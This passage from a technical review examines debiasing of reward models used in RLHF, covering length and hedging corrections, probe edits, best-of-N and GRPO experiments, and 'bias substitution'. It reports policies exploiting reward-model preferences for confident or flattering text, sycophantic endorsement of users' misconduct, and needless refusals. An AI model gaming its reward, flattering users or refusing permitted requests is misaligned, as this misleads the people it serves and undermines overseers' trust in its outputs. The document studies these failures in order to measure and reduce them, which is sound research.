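The edit that produced this gain also made the four recent models worse in one respect. By the team's own target, a right answer should score higher without the hedge. Before the edit, when a model had identified the right answer, it scored the direct version above the hedged one 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. After the edit, it did so only 56% to 77% of the time.

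The remaining preference for direct answers depends much more on whether the model has identified the correct answer. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B originally almost always favoured the direct version of the correct answer, whether or not it had identified that answer. After the edit, it favoured the direct version 65% of the time when it had identified the answer and 34% of the time when it hadn't.

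A related experiment added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured the rank correlation between the label a reward model scored highest and whether the model had identified the answer. Fully removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Full removal can therefore harm a model whose response to stated confidence is already well founded. At half strength, the correlation in Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35.

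In the position probe, which uses multiple-choice questions, all five reward models were more accurate when the correct answer was in certain positions. On mathematics questions with four options, the edit cut the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. Skywork-Llama-8B's standard deviation was 7.6 points before the edit and did not improve.

### Biases that one direction could not remove

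One of the two biases that resisted this kind of correction is agreement with the user. Fein's team added a suggested answer to the prompt and kept only questions that each reward model answered correctly without it. When the suggestion was wrong, the models switched to it 24% to 63% of the time.

Removing the direction for agreement also reduced helpful agreement. On BigBench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. But on questions it had originally got wrong, it accepted correct suggestions 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. AllenAI-Llama-8B got worse in both ways on mathematics, with harmful agreement rising from 75.6% to 88.7% and helpful agreement falling from 96.3% to 27.6%.

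Reward models can also prefer the writing style of particular language models. The team measured how probable each response was under one language model compared with nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The average absolute correlation was only about 0.1, but all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The team think a single global correction won't work here because the style is hard to separate from the content.

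A separate test supports the distinction between biases that are easy and hard to remove. The team trained a classifier on each reward model's internal representation, removed the direction it used, and trained a second classifier. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. For the four recent models, the first classifier distinguished verbose from concise answers almost perfectly, while the second scored between 0.51 and 0.77. The first classifier scored only 0.49 to 0.77 at distinguishing harmful from helpful agreement across the five models, so there was no clean direction to remove.

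The 0.77 for length is from the smallest Skywork model, whose representation still contained a good deal of information about length after the edit. Training a new reward head on that representation could bring the bias back.

### Effects outside the probe's own data

The length edit lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by about one percentage point, and the other edits lowered it by no more than that. Fein's team conclude that the edits don't significantly degrade the models, but their statistical test only rules out a loss of more than five points. AllenAI-Llama-8B passed the test even though its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 77.9% under the length edit. A loss of that size would matter to a developer choosing between two versions of one model.

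The same benchmark tests the length probe on unfamiliar material. DeBERTa's rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.611 to 0.067. AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441, and the 95% intervals for those two figures do not overlap.

The team treat this rise as the intended repair, because AllenAI-Llama-8B had scored verbose correct solutions too low. However, the model already scored longer responses higher on RewardBench 2 before the edit, so the two tests gave opposite signs. Both results can be accurate, because the mathematics test adds padding to one solution, while the correlation on RewardBench 2 also reflects real differences in quality and differences between prompts. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 1.9 points as the correlation rose, so there is little evidence that the repair helped outside mathematics.

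None of these results shows reliance moving from one feature to another. The study measures each probe's effect on its own bias and on general accuracy, not whether the length probe changes how the model treats hedging. A tester could predict that effect from the weights. Let $w$ be the reward head's weights, $p$ the direction removed and $u$ the direction of a second feature, with $p$ and $u$ both of length one. After full removal, the weight along $u$ is

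$$w'^\top u = w^\top u - (w^\top p)(p^\top u)$$

The second feature's weight stays the same only if the two directions are at right angles or the head gave no weight to $p$. If the head rewarded length with a weight of 1 and the hedging direction had a cosine of 0.3 with the length direction, the weight on hedging would fall by 0.3. If the head penalised length, the weight on hedging would rise. Measuring every bias after every edit would test these predictions.

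### From length to Markdown

Shinoda and colleagues measured formatting before and after two length corrections. For each of about 60,000 prompts, they had each reward model choose the best and worst of five existing responses. They then counted how often the best response had more of a given feature than the worst.

| Reward model | More length | More bold type | More exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|---|
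| GRM, original | 54.9% | 65.3% | 67.6% |
| GRM, length penalty | 25.7% | 55.4% | 59.0% |
| GRM, length regression | 52.7% | 63.5% | 66.3% |
| FsfairX, original | 63.2% | 67.1% | 52.0% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 41.1% | 59.3% | 48.7% |
| FsfairX, length regression | 41.7% | 61.3% | 47.6% |

After correcting for length, the share of chosen responses with more bold type went down in all four cases, so the correction did not make these models choose more heavily formatted responses.

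This does not show that the models put less weight on bold type, because the comparison doesn't hold length constant. The length penalty subtracts a multiple of length, which leaves every other coefficient unchanged, so reliance on bold type stayed exactly the same on these responses. The length regression subtracts a curve in length, which can change the other coefficients only through the curve's departure from a straight line.

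The falls are also about as large as an unchanged weight on formatting would produce. With an independent quality term of variance one added to the earlier example, the original model scores the more formatted response higher in 65.6% of random pairs. The share falls to 57.0% after the correction for length alone and to 59.3% after the correction based on both features, even though the weight on formatting is 0.3 in all three cases. Retraining without length doubles that weight, but the share is only 67.2%. A count like Shinoda's can therefore stay almost level while reliance on formatting doubles, so the regression on all features is necessary.

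Shinoda's neuron edit could have shifted weight between features, but it targets length, bold type and three other features at once, so it can't isolate a shift from one to another. On FsfairX, the share with more bold type rose slightly, from 67.1% to 68.3%, while length barely changed.

According to Shinoda's team, *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that lists, links, bold type and emojis all shift reward models' preferences. Reliance could therefore move from length to formatting, but this finding doesn't show that reward models respond more strongly to formatting after a length correction.

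A tester can use existing RM-Bench data to look for a shift in reliance from length to formatting. The benchmark's Hard score averages pairs that differ in length with pairs that differ mainly in Markdown, but the tester can report them separately. The length pairs compare concise right answers with detailed plain-text wrong ones, and the formatting pairs compare detailed plain-text right answers with wrong ones in Markdown. If debiasing raises accuracy on the length pairs and lowers it on the formatting pairs, the model may have shifted its reliance to formatting. The test is imperfect because removing the Markdown also shortened many of the responses.

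### From length to hedging and flattery

Two correlations support the idea that reliance moves from length to confidence. Lamparth and colleagues collect evidence that language models write longer answers when unsure, because they hedge and elaborate. They also cite *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which found that reward models score the same response higher when it comes with a higher stated confidence. Fein's results on hedged answers are consistent with this.

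A length correction could discourage hedging even if it leaves the reward model's weight on hedging unchanged. Suppose the model gives length a weight of 0.5 and hedging a weight of −0.3, and adding a caveat raises hedging by one unit and length by 0.4. The caveat changes the score by $-0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = -0.1$. Once the correction sets the weight on length to zero, the same caveat lowers the score by 0.3, three times as much.

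Rewrites for this feature should therefore come in two versions. The version left longer by the added caveat measures the full effect of adding it, and the version trimmed to the original length measures reliance on hedging.

None of the studies just described measured how a reward model scores hedging before and after a length correction. Lamparth's team propose regressing scores on stated confidence within each prompt, controlling for length, but have not run this regression. Their evidence of a shift comes from training a policy, which is a different test.

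For flattery, even the direction of a possible shift is uncertain. Lamparth's team analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to people on a Reddit forum who asked whether they had behaved badly. In each case, other users thought they had. Replies that endorsed the behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), controlling for the model and the prompt. When the models instead gave a separate yes-or-no verdict, siding with the person was not reliably linked to reply length.

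Shinoda's team tested a penalty of 0.001 per character, at which a difference of 124.5 characters changes the reward gap by about 0.12 points. If two replies had equal scores before the penalty, the endorsing one would then have a 53% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula, so the penalty would slightly favour flattery.

Other work suggests the opposite, that correcting for length might reduce flattery too. Lamparth's team cite a study by Beigi and colleagues (2026) in which responses that exploit a reward model through verbosity and through flattery have nearly identical internal representations, and a policy trained to exploit one also did more of the other. One study measures brief endorsement and the other measures wordy exploitation, so a tester should measure the link between length and flattery on the responses the reward model will actually score.

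### An earlier parallel in image classifiers

Stronger before-and-after evidence of a shift comes from computer vision. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studied image classifiers that could use two shortcuts, only one of which was labelled for correction. According to Lamparth's summary, methods that reduced reliance on the labelled shortcut increased reliance on the other, compared with ordinary training. Performance on images with neither shortcut improved relative to performance on other images, so the correction also had benefits.

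This matches the retrained model in the earlier example, which doubled its weight on formatting after losing access to length. The comparison applies best to methods that retrain a reward model. It gives little reason to expect the same shift from a correction that only subtracts a multiple of length from finished scores.

The evidence from retrained reward models is weaker. Li's team found that adding a sycophancy term to DIR partly reversed the fall in the correlation between score and length. This compares a second feature, length, before and after the term was added, but the change was small, and a correlation doesn't show that the model relies on length. Bharadwaj's team found that miscalibration rose for structure and sycophancy, but over-correction of those same features explains this better than reliance moving from one feature to another.

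## Testing the debiased model under optimisation

Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning favour responses with unusually high scores. After training, a policy writes responses unlike those in a fixed test set, and a correction that works on ordinary responses may fail on these. To check whether it does, a tester has to optimise against the original and debiased reward models in the same way and compare the results.

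### Best-of-N and the KL penalty

Best-of-N sampling is the cheaper test, because the policy itself doesn't change. It also shows how selection magnifies a bias. Take the illustrative reward model from earlier, which scores a response as $q + w\,\ell$, with quality $q$ and length $\ell$ independent. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 responses scores about 2.3 standard deviations above the average one. Its advantages in length and quality, in standard deviations, are:

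| Weight on length ($w$) | Agreement with people on pairs | Extra length | Extra quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 73.4% | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 (the same as people) | 75.7% | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| 0 | 74.3% | 0 | 2.3 |

Agreement on pairs varies by less than three points, but the effect on length is large.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy $\pi_0$, so training maximises

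$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy $\pi$ has moved and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best possible policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

A three-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds relative to another response by 20 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 400 when $\beta = 0.5$.

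Halving $\beta$ has the same effect on training as doubling every score, so the scale of the scores affects the trained policy even though it doesn't change preference accuracy. If debiasing shrinks the scores, the policy will move less during training, and a tester could mistake this weaker optimisation for a successful correction.

### A length penalty during training

Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens when a policy trains with a length penalty. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and the scores came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes several responses to each prompt, here four, and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. The team subtracted the penalty from each score:

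$$r' = r - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the response. They trained with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value.

To measure confidence, they asked each policy 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that each of its answers was right. The AUROC below is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 would mean that stated confidence is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

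| Measure | Starting policy | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence for correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Right answers dropped when the user objects | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

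At $\lambda = 8$, the policy was more confident and less accurate, and its confidence was a poorer guide to whether it was right. These changes were statistically significant. MMLU accuracy and sycophancy (the last row) did not change reliably. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at about their starting levels, so the penalty caused the changes at $\lambda = 8$.

A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the penalty worked. Lamparth's team interpret the result as bias substitution, in which the policy exploited the reward model's preference for confident answers once length no longer raised the reward. The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence for this explanation. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but lower accuracy accounted for 0.15 of the increase and higher confidence for only 0.04.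 The team did not test whether confident wording raised the scores of the trained policy's responses, or count refusals, which would also lower TriviaQA accuracy.

The penalty may have been too strong. Training capped responses at 256 tokens, so even the unpenalised policy had little room to become verbose. At $\lambda = 4$, responses were about as long as the starting policy's, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were within or near the margin of error. Clear damage appeared at $\lambda = 8$, when responses were 11% shorter than at the start. That setting subtracts 8 points per 100 tokens. The penalty of 0.001 per character used in other studies subtracts about 0.4 points per 100 tokens, assuming four characters per token, although score scales differ between reward models.

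The team chose the length penalty by hand and left the reward model unchanged, so this did not test a retrained debiased model. Because subtracting a multiple of length does not change how much the scores depend on other features, any shift towards confidence must have come from how the policy responded to the new scores. Retraining the reward model could cause a further shift.

Other evidence makes substitution plausible. Lamparth's team cite *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026), which found that the same Skywork model rewards invented supporting details and triple spaces between words. They also cite *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which policies trained with a similar length penalty still got worse late in training. The remaining problem was needless refusals, but the study did not measure whether the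 penalty had increased them.

### Classes of outcome

Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a correction by comparing the policy trained on the original scores with the one trained on the corrected scores. They check whether average true quality or the average level of any other spurious feature changed.

| True quality | No other spurious feature changed | Another spurious feature changed |
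|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Contaminated success |
| Did not change | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Fell | Over-correction | Harmful bias substitution |

"Over-correction" here describes the policy's quality, not the weight the reward model gives a feature. A reward model that undervalues length could still produce a better policy than one that overvalues it.

The classification counts a change in either direction, so a length correction that also reduced flattery would be classed as a contaminated success. Testers should therefore report the direction of each change as well as the class. The class can also depend on the data used to fit the correction. Lamparth's team treat this as a separate problem and recommend fitting the correction on at least two sources of preferences, such as human votes and a language model's judgements.

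### What a fixed test set cannot show

The team prove that no score computed on a fixed test set can always distinguish between success, contaminated success, bias substitution and over-correction, even if the tester knows the true quality of every test response. The result applies to preference accuracy, RM-Bench's style scores and the correlation between score and length.

The proof uses one reward model, one correction and one test set with four different starting policies. Suppose people care only about quality, but the original score is the sum of length, flattery and quality, $r = \ell + f + q$. The correction removes length, leaving $r' = f + q$. Every test score is the same in all four cases because the test doesn't use the starting policy.

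The trained policies still differ. Let the features of the starting policy's responses follow normal distributions with variance one. Training on a reward with weights $c$ shifts the average features by $\Sigma c/\beta$, where $\Sigma$ contains the correlations between features in those responses. Removing the weight of 1 on length therefore changes average flattery and quality by

$$-\frac{\mathrm{corr}(\ell, f)}{\beta} \qquad \text{and} \qquad -\frac{\mathrm{corr}(\ell, q)}{\beta}$$

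If better responses tend to be longer, a policy that no longer seeks length also loses some quality. With $\beta = 1$, four starting policies give four outcomes:

| Correlation of length with flattery | Correlation of length with quality | Change in flattery | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
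| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Over-correction |

The published proof uses a positive correlation between length and the second spurious feature, so the second feature falls in its example of substitution. This table uses a negative correlation, which gives the more familiar case where the policy exploits the second feature more.

The companion theorem shows that a tester who knows the true quality and the spurious features of the responses from both trained policies can always identify the class. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those quantities define the classes. In practice, the theorem is useful as a list of what to measure. But nobody has a perfect measure of true quality or a complete list of spurious features, so a test can rule out substitution only among the features it measured.

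Both theorems assume that rewards and features are bounded on the starting policy's responses, that no feature duplicates the others, and that training reaches the exact optimum of the KL objective. Each feature must also be able to vary while the others stay fixed, which is only roughly true of text. A ten-word answer, for example, has little room for bullet points. The classes depend on averages, so they can miss a correction that makes some responses much more flattering and others less.

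The impossibility result shows that fixed tests can fail for some starting policies, but not how often they do, so they may still be useful. Lamparth's team describe an experiment from *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) with ten reward models trained on increasingly noisy labels. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N sampling and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning, as scored by other reward models. These correlations are strong enough for rejecting a poor reward model, but too weak for choosing between an original and a debiased version with similar accuracy.

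The proof also requires the test responses to come from a source other than the starting policy. If a tester samples them from the starting policy and knows $\beta$, weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ estimates what the trained policy would produce. This works only for mild optimisation. If scores for a prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the effective sample size is a fraction $e^{-s^2/\beta^2}$ of the number of responses. That fraction is 37% at $s = \beta$, under 2% at $s = 2\beta$, and about 1 in 8,000 at $s = 3\beta$.

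### Re-testing two corrections with best-of-64

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two published length corrections, Huang's regression and Fein's probe edit, on the five reward models that Fein's team used. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct generated 64 responses to each prompt, and each reward model chose one before correction and one after. The prompts came from AlpacaEval and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The team fitted the corrections on separate prompts.

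Across all AlpacaEval responses, the regression reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, so the table gives the average correlation within prompts. It also gives how often an automatic judge with length control preferred the response the corrected model selected to the one the original model selected.

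| Reward model | Correlation, original | Correlation, regression | Correlation, probe edit | Win rate, regression | Win rate, probe edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
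| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

After the regression, all three Skywork models favoured shorter responses instead of longer ones. On GSM8K the regression had the opposite effect, leaving all five models with a positive correlation between length and score within prompts. The four recent models started close to zero and ended between +0.07 and +0.15. This is probably because harder problems get longer solutions and lower scores, which the regression would treat as a penalty on length.

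The regression lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on the selected GSM8K solutions from 71.5% to 67.9% and changed the other four models' accuracy by less than a point each. The probe edit changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points on the recent models and raised DeBERTa's from 32.8% to 36.4%.

The probe edit had an advantage over the regression because the team estimated its direction from long and short responses to the same prompt. The regression could have the same advantage if the tester first subtracted each prompt's average score and length. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both the probe paper and this re-test. The re-test also used the regression at its default strength, without tuning it.

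Most of the win rates are within two points of 50%, and length control can itself favour a particular response length. The result for AllenAI-Llama-8B is stronger evidence of a real difference. The probe edit brought the correlation between reward and response length within prompts close to zero, but the edited model's selections lost to the original's in 54% of comparisons. The original model had slightly favoured shorter responses, and removing that preference made its choices worse. The tests did not measure confidence, flattery or formatting in the selected responses, so they can show that a correction failed but not whether it replaced one bias with another.

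### Policies trained on a corrected model's choices

Shinoda and colleagues also trained policies on the best and worst responses that each reward model had picked. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs without using scores during training. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the policy's answers on AlpacaEval with its own. GPT-4o also graded the policy from 1 to 10 on a second benchmark, MT-Bench. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

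| Reward model behind the policy | Length-controlled win rate | Plain win rate | Length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 26.1% | 32.1% | 1,968 | 7.34 |
| GRM, original | 37.5% | 47.5% | 2,193 | 7.45 |
| GRM, length penalty | 44.5% | 40.2% | 1,571 | 7.29 |
| GRM, length regression | 39.8% | 47.6% | 2,119 | 7.58 |
| GRM, neuron edit | 41.9% | 50.1% | 2,201 | 7.53 |
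| FsfairX, original | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 | 7.64 |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 | 7.60 |
| FsfairX, length regression | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 | 7.44 |
| FsfairX, neuron edit | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 | 7.62 |

With GRM, the length penalty raised the length-controlled win rate by 7.0 points and lowered the plain win rate by 7.3. The two rates also moved in these directions with FsfairX, and with both reward models when the policy was Gemma-2-9B. Whether the penalty improved the policy therefore depends on how much of the judge's preference for longer answers is legitimate. Earlier comparisons with human judgements gave conflicting results, so the win rates alone can't answer this, and people would need to compare the answers.

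The plain win rate fell more with GRM than with FsfairX for both policies. Before correction, GRM had shown little preference for length on RewardBench, while FsfairX had shown a strong one. After training with the penalised GRM, Llama wrote answers 20% shorter than it had before any training. These results suggest that GRM needed less correction than it received.

The neuron edit raised the length-controlled win rate in all four combinations of reward model and policy, and raised the plain win rate in three of them. This is surprising, since the edit barely changed accuracy on RewardBench or RM-Bench. The edit may have helped in a way that those benchmarks don't measure, but many of the gains are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a difference of two or three points in the plain win rate could be due to chance.

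Higher benchmark accuracy did not guarantee a better policy. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 96.6% on RewardBench, against 89.0% for GRM, but the Llama policy trained on its choices had a length-controlled win rate of 40.6% and a plain win rate of 49.6%. The policy trained using the much smaller GRM with the neuron edit did slightly better on both.

DPO is a weaker test of a reward model than reinforcement learning. The reward model scored only existing responses, so the policy could not find new ways to raise the score.

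In *BiasReducer*, policies trained with GRPO on an edited Mistral-7B reward model were less verbose and less sycophantic than policies trained on the original. An automatic judge rated the edited model's policies higher in quality for Qwen3-4B (4.53 against 4.29 out of 10) and about equal for Llama-3.2-3B (4.01 against 4.02).

### What published papers measured

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing bias in reward models or in preference training, and none reported enough to establish success under their classification:

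- **Five** show true quality falling in at least one setting. For Huang's regression and Fein's probe edit, the evidence is the best-of-64 re-test.
- **Twelve** report a better policy but do not measure a stated set of other spurious features.
- **Thirteen** do not isolate the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's responses.

This standard is demanding, and a method that doesn't meet it hasn't necessarily failed. Several of the surveyed papers report large gains. According to the survey, training on scores corrected with Huang's regression raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for Llama policies and 7 points for Gemma policies. With RRM, the rate rose from 33.5% to 52.5%. But a length-controlled win rate wouldn't necessarily show that a policy had become overconfident. Crome's paper is one of the few that report another behaviour, which is how often harmless requests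 were refused. With best-of-N sampling, these refusals were 0.1 to 0.7 points more common than with the ordinary reward model.

Published results for ODIN also conflict. The ODIN paper found that its policies gave better answers than ordinary policies when the answers were the same length. Bu's team, who compared policies after the same number of training steps, found ODIN's slightly worse. In a test by Kim and colleagues (2026), ODIN's policy had a length-controlled win rate of 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the ordinary policy and 17.0% for the starting policy. Since ODIN's policy did worse than the starting policy, that training run may have failed. Comparing policies at the same training step can favour whichever reward model changes the policy faster, while comparing them at the same length leaves out any benefit from choosing a better length.

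### A minimal test protocol

Lamparth's team recommend testing with at least two starting policies, using best-of-N or a short training run, and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. A workable version is:

1. **Choose the starting policies.** Use the policy that the reward model will actually train and one from a different model family.
2. **Fix the measures in advance.** Choose a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the reward model, and list the features to track. Include refusals and formatting as well as length, confidence and sycophancy. Decide how large a change in each would matter.
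3. **Run best-of-N on shared responses.** Draw 64 responses per prompt once, then let the original and debiased models choose from the same set. Measure the correlation between score and length within each prompt. If the debiased model already chooses worse responses here, there is little reason to pay for training.
4. **Train policies with both reward models.** Best-of-N can't reveal responses that the starting policy almost never writes. Use the same prompts and settings for both models, with several values of $\beta$, and record the KL divergence and the standard deviation of the scores. Compare the policies at similar divergence and again at similar length.
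5. **Repeat each run with several seeds.** In the length-penalty experiment, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at $\lambda = 8$ ran from 0.29 to 0.52 even after averaging four seeds. A single run could have shown almost no loss.
6. **Check quality in two ways.** Use questions with known answers that the policy must answer freely, because multiple-choice accuracy missed the damage in that experiment. For open-ended prompts, have people compare the two policies' answers without knowing which is which. Detecting a true win rate of 55% takes about 800 comparisons.
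7. **Measure every listed feature on both policies' responses.** Give the size and direction of each change with its interval, including the features that did not move.
8. **If quality fell, try a weaker correction.** Apply a quarter, half and three quarters of it. If one of these beats the original reward model, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing something that people value, and changing its strength won't fix that.
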